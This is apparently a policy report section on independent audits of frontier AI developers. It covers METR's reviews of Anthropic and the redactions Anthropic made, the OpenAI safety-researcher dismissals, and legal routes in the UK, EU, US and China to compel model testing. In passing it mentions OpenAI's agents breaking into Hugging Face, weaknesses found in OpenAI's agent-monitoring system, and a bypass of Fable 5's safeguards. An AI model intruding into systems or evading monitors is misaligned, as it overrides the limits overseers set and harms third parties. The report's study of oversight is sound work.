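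In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

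METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed. These findings show that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic, although a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a draft without being asked.

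Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms for later work. A METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the team had six members, that Anthropic gave them company computers and office space, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

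Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture had agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's models and to sell services built on them. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to want a good relationship with the company.

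Not everybody accepts that METR is independent either. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of those companies' employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation whose funder, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. With about 35 staff, METR could not keep track of a company that employs thousands, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

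The last two points are the strongest. The funding argument is rather weak, since Gyges concedes that nobody can prove the money was meant for METR, and METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's reviews are also harsher than one would expect from a captured evaluator. But Gyges is right that an accountant with similar social ties to a client would probably have to stand aside. Gyges is also right that Amodei's comparison with the supervisors governments place inside banks is misleading, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

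### The redacted report

METR's most important work at Anthropic so far was a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI.

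They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The main published estimate of the speed-up, based on benchmark scores, is 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

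METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and the agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This is a valuable safeguard, because readers at least know that something is missing. Redaction is not always so heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The later study examined in more depth how one company develops its models, and more of the evidence in a deeper evaluation will be trade secrets.

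Anthropic also influenced what METR studied. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the work, the company dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

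The work did expose a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

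The public wording was accurate but made the result sound more reassuring than it was. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public learned how close the estimate was only because someone had read both versions.

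### The letters between the Commons committee and Anthropic

Liam Byrne wrote to Anthropic for the Commons business committee on 27 November, asking for the full report and the reasons for the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. But it would not give the committee the full report or the omitted information, because that information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

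Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter under the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this did not prevent Anthropic from showing them in confidence to a committee of Parliament. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

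Anthropic's reason for not publishing is plausible. If the redacted pages explain how the company sped up its research, publishing them would help its competitors do the same, and Anthropic says it wants the whole industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more for a given passage.

Byrne's request avoids most of this objection, since MPs do not build AI models. But Anthropic has some reason to hesitate. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook papers that a Californian court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. A company might reasonably want a firmer guarantee of secrecy than a chairman's letter. It could also offer to let a few members read the report in a secure room, without giving them a copy.

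In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned in September against relying too heavily on evaluators' private judgement. Cotra argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is so young that companies make few claims an auditor could cleanly verify, so publishing the evidence matters more than certifying conclusions. If anyone can examine the evidence, it also matters less whether the auditor has friends at the company. Readers of METR's November report, however, had to trust METR's judgement on the points where Anthropic had removed the evidence.

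### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

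OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. The company did not say publicly what information the researchers had shared or how.

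After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job, but that he was told OpenAI was firing him for the way he communicated with METR and was given no further details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also gives Balesni's side. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

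Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something outside the agreed limits, which an employer is entitled to enforce. But OpenAI's explanation is too vague for outsiders to judge, or for its remaining staff to know exactly what they may tell an evaluator. The three researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, employees who are unsure of the rules will probably refer METR's questions to the legal department.

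OpenAI did not stop METR from publishing criticism. On 22 October METR released the results of a three-week exercise by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. The two found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. But they tested the system as it was up to 21 July, so their findings cannot show whether staff have become more guarded since the dismissals.

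### Ways to reduce the dependence

Each of the usual remedies deals with a different tie:

| Remedy | What the company loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The choice of auditor, and the power to drop a critical one | Control over what the auditor sees; too few auditors |
| A levy pays for audits | The power to reward or punish an auditor through its fee | Pressure on whoever spends the money |
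| A public body accredits auditors | The option of hiring an unqualified or careless one | Competition among accredited auditors to please clients |
| Cooling-off periods | The chance to tempt auditors with jobs and side contracts | Friendships and shared beliefs |
| Legal protection for auditors and staff who help them | The threat of lawsuits or dismissal | Control over the scope of the audit |
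| Confidential disclosure to a public body | The last word on what the evidence shows | The public has to trust that body |

Assigning auditors to firms comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, especially if another team rechecks some of the results. It would suit the DSA's audits, since several large firms already do them and could swap clients. But it doesn't increase the number of qualified auditors. A central body appoints the auditors of nearly all English councils, which keeps councils from choosing their own, yet auditors finished only about 1% of the 2022–23 audits on time. A regulator that had to assign frontier audits today would have very few auditors to choose from.

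A levy is easier to arrange. The US body that oversees financial auditors already gets most of its budget from fees on listed companies and brokers, and no company can lower its fee by getting a better result. Frontier developers could pay according to their revenue or computing power. The money would also help train more auditors. But METR takes no cash from developers, so a levy would not have changed the redactions in its November report.

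An accreditor could set minimum standards for evaluators' skill and independence. It could also require them to publish their conflicts of interest, as METR has done voluntarily, and withdraw accreditation from those that hide them. Accreditation would help most when many new firms enter the market and buyers cannot tell which are good.

Cooling-off periods are trickier. American rules require members of an audit team to wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client. A similar rule for AI would have ruled out the talks between Anthropic and METR's employee. But evaluators need nearly the same skills as the developers' own researchers, and developers can pay much more. Some good candidates would refuse an evaluator's job if it kept them out of the rest of the industry for long. A one-year ban on joining companies they have personally audited seems a reasonable compromise.

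Legal protection would cost little and address several of the problems of 2026. British law already lets a bank's auditor report concerns to the regulator without breaching its duty of confidence to the bank, and sometimes requires it to. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects safety staff who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to act, but it does not list outside evaluators among the people they may tell. A law could add accredited evaluators to that list and specify which subjects employees may always discuss with them. It could also require a company that drops an evaluator to publish its reasons, along with a statement from the evaluator. British company law has a similar rule for financial auditors, and one for evaluators would have been useful when X replaced FTI.

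Assigning auditors at random, paying them well and protecting them legally would not settle the argument over Anthropic's redactions, because the evidence would still contain trade secrets. The best remedy for that is to let a public body read the full report and say publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. AISI has the expertise and already keeps developers' secrets, but it relies on Anthropic's goodwill for access to models. A regulator with its own right to see the evidence could disagree with Anthropic more freely.

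## Can a national law reach developers based abroad?

Parliament can pass a law giving Britain the right to inspect all leading developers' frontier models, but enforcing it is harder because these companies keep most of their computers and model weights abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but an American owner, and most of the other leading developers are Chinese.

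A company based abroad may refuse to comply. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay, and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. American courts do not usually enforce other countries' penalties, so a company without staff or assets in Britain can ignore a British fine.

A company may also withdraw its product. According to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple in early 2025 to provide a way into users' encrypted backups. Instead, Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to British customers. The US government took Apple's side, and that August its director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But Britain reportedly issued a narrower order soon afterwards.

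The company's home government may also interfere, as the White House did when it asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

Frontier developers are unlikely to defy British law as 4chan has, because they have British customers, London offices and reputations to protect. The other two dangers are more serious.

### What Britain could use as leverage

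Britain's strongest leverage over developers based abroad is access to its market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Italy has fewer people than Britain, so a medium-sized country can get a foreign developer to make changes, at least when they are easy to make.

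Whether a developer would accept a test depends largely on where the law forbids release before the test is done. Suppose a new model would earn £100 million a week worldwide, including £4 million from Britain, and the test takes four weeks. If the law only forbids offering the model in Britain before the test, waiting costs the developer £16 million. If it forbids launching the model anywhere, waiting costs £400 million, nearly twice what the model would earn in Britain in a year, so the developer would do better not to offer it in Britain.

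A British duty would therefore work best if it applied only to the British launch. But AISI might then see a model only after millions of people abroad had started using it, some of whom could use it to attack British networks. British companies would also get new models late, including ones that could help them defend those networks.

The government could also refuse to buy any model that AISI has not tested. It could do this without waiting for an AI bill. But public contracts in one country bring in a small share of a large developer's revenue, and a refusal would also hurt the departments that wanted the product.

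Parliament can regulate data centres in Britain, whoever owns them. It could require their operators to check that AISI has tested any frontier model they host. But developers could respond by serving British users from data centres abroad, so a strict rule might drive away investment without giving AISI any models to test.

Finally, a law could gain leverage over a foreign developer through its staff in Britain, by putting the duty on its British subsidiary and the subsidiary's managers. The Online Safety Act already makes senior managers criminally liable for some failures to give Ofcom information. But a subsidiary may not control the model's weights, and a company can move its staff abroad. This approach would also put the most pressure on Google DeepMind, which is the most established developer in Britain and already cooperates with AISI.

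None of this would stop people from downloading a Chinese model. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, rose from under 2% of traffic on the platform OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can switch models easily, so the figure overstates China's share of all AI use. If a British law led American companies to withhold their best models, more people could turn to models whose makers have no duty to Britain.

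### The EU's power to evaluate models

The EU has the clearest legal power to examine frontier models. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer from outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it for the authorities to deal with. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk.

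Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself if the documents were not enough to judge whether the developer complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the market.

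The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. The power is four months old, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 92 is also a weak guarantee of testing before release, because the duties depend mainly on a developer putting a model on the market. A company that used a powerful model only for its own research might avoid those duties.

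The code of practice comes closer to requiring outside examination before launch. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* consists of three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the last of these, developers of models with systemic risk agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model as well as testing it themselves. There are two exceptions:

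- The developer can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

Both exceptions are sensible, but together they give developers a lot of leeway. The developer itself makes the comparison required for the first, and a shortage of evaluators makes the second easy to meet. A developer that relies on the second must account for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment, but does not have to postpone the launch.

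RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the code asks for "appropriate access" without defining it, and that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. That reluctance supports British ministers' argument that a technical institute may learn more than an enforcer. But RUSI also sees an advantage in the EU's approach, because anyone can read in the Act what the authorities may ask for.

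Another advantage of the code, which might matter more after this autumn, is that a developer can meet it by hiring an American evaluator instead of showing an unreleased model to a foreign government. The White House's request about AISI would not have stopped a developer from complying.

The EU has about 450 million people and Britain has nearly 70 million, so it is much harder for developers to withhold their products from the EU. Even so, Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, though the EU's AI Act still applies to the company.

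### American access, with export controls behind it

The US has no general statute for examining frontier models before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), set up a voluntary system. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

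Under the executive order, a developer with a covered model can give the government up to 30 days of access before any other trusted partner gets it. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order still builds much of what a compulsory system would need, because the government will have a way to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

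Ten days later, on 12 June, the government restricted access to two AI models without a licensing law. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular exporter that it needs a licence for a particular product. The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched on 9 June as a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules* explains that Anthropic needed a licence before sharing either model with any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, and had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone.

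HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The government let some vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. People still disagree about why it imposed them. Officials cited a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, fables and hard truths about AI governance* reports a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission.

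The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export-control law poorly suited to restricting models. A Biden-era rule included a category that would have covered model weights, but the Trump administration itself rescinded that rule in May 2025. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, which got its models back within 18 days but meant it never tested the government's power in court. Legion, a legal technology company, did sue after its staff in Canada lost access.

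#### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result of these steps a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and makes the argument at length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, but the government had just forced one developer to withdraw its best models when it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A developer in that position would probably treat the next voluntary request as an order.

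The White House disputes this. An official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Just Security adds that the order could not lawfully have created a compulsory system, because it relied on no statute that would allow one. OpenAI seemed to regard the process as more than a courtesy. It said publicly that it did not want such arrangements to become permanent, according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026).

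Conner is right that the system works like licensing in practice, but it is less open than ordinary licensing, where a company can read the criteria and appeal if it is refused. The government finished its framework in early August but has not published it, so developers cannot tell whether officials treated a competitor more leniently. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that any administration that vets models could use its power over a launch to extract concessions, including on what the models may say. Conner, who comes from the other side of American politics, has much the same fear.

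The system also does little for the public. Neither the order nor the June letter required officials to publish what they found.

Conner says it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. For Britain, this is the most important unanswered question. The June letter applied to all foreign nationals, so as written it would have covered most of AISI's testers. If a British statute had required Anthropic to submit Fable 5 that week, the company would have had to break either British or American law.

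Britain could deal with this by negotiating a standing exemption. In defence, the United States agreed in 2024 to let companies share many controlled technologies with approved users in Britain and Australia without a separate licence each time. A similar exemption for AISI would remove the legal conflict, although the White House could still ask developers to wait.

Even the United States has trouble reaching developers abroad. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says that Trump's framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that." The framework also does not restrict open models after their release. The US government could limit Americans' use of Chinese models by other means, but that would not give anyone access to the models before release.

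### California and New York

American state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to disclose what they do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, including how they use outside assessors. With each new frontier model, they must also publicly report how far outside evaluators were involved, and they can comply by truthfully reporting that none were.

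A 2024 California bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An earlier draft of the state's current law would have introduced audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before the law passed.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but it requires faster reporting of serious incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. Neither law requires an outside audit, but a Michigan bill introduced in June 2025 would require one every year.

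US state laws can reach AI companies more easily than a British law can, since several of the companies are based in California. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A state law requiring outside audits would be an obvious target, and the companies might also challenge it on free-speech grounds.

### China's tests before launch

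China already examines generative AI services before the public can use them. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The provider has to go through several steps:

1. It assesses the service against a national technical standard, or hires an outside body to do so.
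2. It files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with information about its training data and test questions.
3. Officials review the filing and put their own questions to the model.
4. If the provincial and national authorities are satisfied, the service goes on a public register and can launch.

Under the 2024 version of the standard, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion and discrimination to breaches of privacy. It must test its model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer. The 5% limit stops a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive.

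These are real thresholds, which Western tests of frontier models mostly lack. But many of them concern political content, and a model that is very good at cyberattacks could still pass. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. The register had 302 entries at the end of 2024. It gives each service's name, provider, location and filing number, but no test results.

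China deals with foreign developers by blocking their services. Its measures let the internet regulator have other agencies take technical action against services from abroad that break the rules. Britain could block a website too, but it would find it much harder to cut businesses off from software they already depend on.

| Place | Can the authorities insist on an examination? | Who examines the model? | What does the public see? |
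|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No | AISI, if the developer agrees | Some results |
| EU | Yes, mainly after launch | The AI Office or experts it appoints; under the code, also evaluators the developer finds | No automatic publication of the AI Office's results |
| US government | Not under the June order, but it has used export controls | Government agencies | Neither the framework nor the benchmark |
| California | No | The developer, and outsiders if it chooses | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model |
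| New York, from January 2027 | No | The developer, and outsiders if it chooses | Much the same as in California |
| China | Yes, before a public launch | The provider or a body it hires, then officials | A register of services, without results |

### One test for several countries

Mutual recognition would let one trusted test count in several countries. Britain already does something similar with medicines: since January 2024, its regulator has been able to approve a drug by relying partly on a decision by a trusted counterpart, such as the American or EU regulator. For AI, mutual recognition would save time. If American officials took their full 30 days and European evaluators then took the code's 20 business days, a developer would wait about 58 days. If both groups tested at once, the wait would be about 30 days, and if one accepted the other's results, there would also be less work.

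Governments have wanted cross-border testing of AI models since the Bletchley summit in 2023. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* describes a plan for agencies in ten countries and the EU to test new models before and after release. AISI and its American counterpart ran joint tests in 2024, but each still did its own work on the same model.

Accepting another country's results is riskier, because mutual recognition spreads mistakes as quickly as it spreads good tests. Aviation regulators around the world had largely relied on the American regulator's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX when two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. European officials then insisted on their own review, and let the aircraft fly again two months after the Americans did.

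Recognition also requires each country to know what the other tested. The American benchmark is classified and concentrates on cyber abilities, so Britain could not publicly rely on it, though the two countries' intelligence agencies may share more in private. The EU's code also covers risks such as loss of control and harmful manipulation. Countries would probably have to recognise each other's results one risk at a time. Britain could accept an American result on cyberattacks, for example, and ask another institute about manipulation.

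A country may want to see a model first, which is a separate aim from avoiding repeated tests. Early access to a powerful cyber model lets it secure its own networks first and perhaps use the model itself. According to HSF Kramer, the US government is pursuing both access for its own use and limits on access abroad. Better standards would not remove the incentive to be first, since only one country can be. A short period of US-only access, followed by simultaneous access for a few allied institutes, seems more realistic than equal access from the start.

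Countries without frontier developers could improve their position by acting together. In the earlier example, a British ban on launching a model anywhere before it was tested would fail because Britain brought in only 4% of the model's revenue. If a group of countries that brought in 30% imposed the same test, leaving them all would cost the developer about £1.6 billion a year, four times the cost of accepting the test and delaying the launch by four weeks.

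Such a group would need to share one test, or the delays would add up again. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises closer work on AI security and international governance. But Norway and Britain would need several larger partners to put this kind of pressure on a developer.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026, might become the start of such a group. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories include nine countries, among them France, Canada, Japan and the UK, and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The UK seems to have joined slightly late. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)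 lists only six countries, without the UK, and says the declaration remains open to others. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), which describes Burnham's call with Macron on the launch day, does not mention a signature.

The declaration's general promises are fairly strong. The signatories commit to complying strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include stress-test results. This would make it much easier for one country to use another's tests.

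The developers' specific promise is weaker. They promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already lets AISI test some of its models could keep this promise without changing anything. The text does not specify who decides what is appropriate, how much access evaluators get or whether they see a model before launch.

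*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Britain therefore gained several possible partners for a common test, but no promise from the United States.
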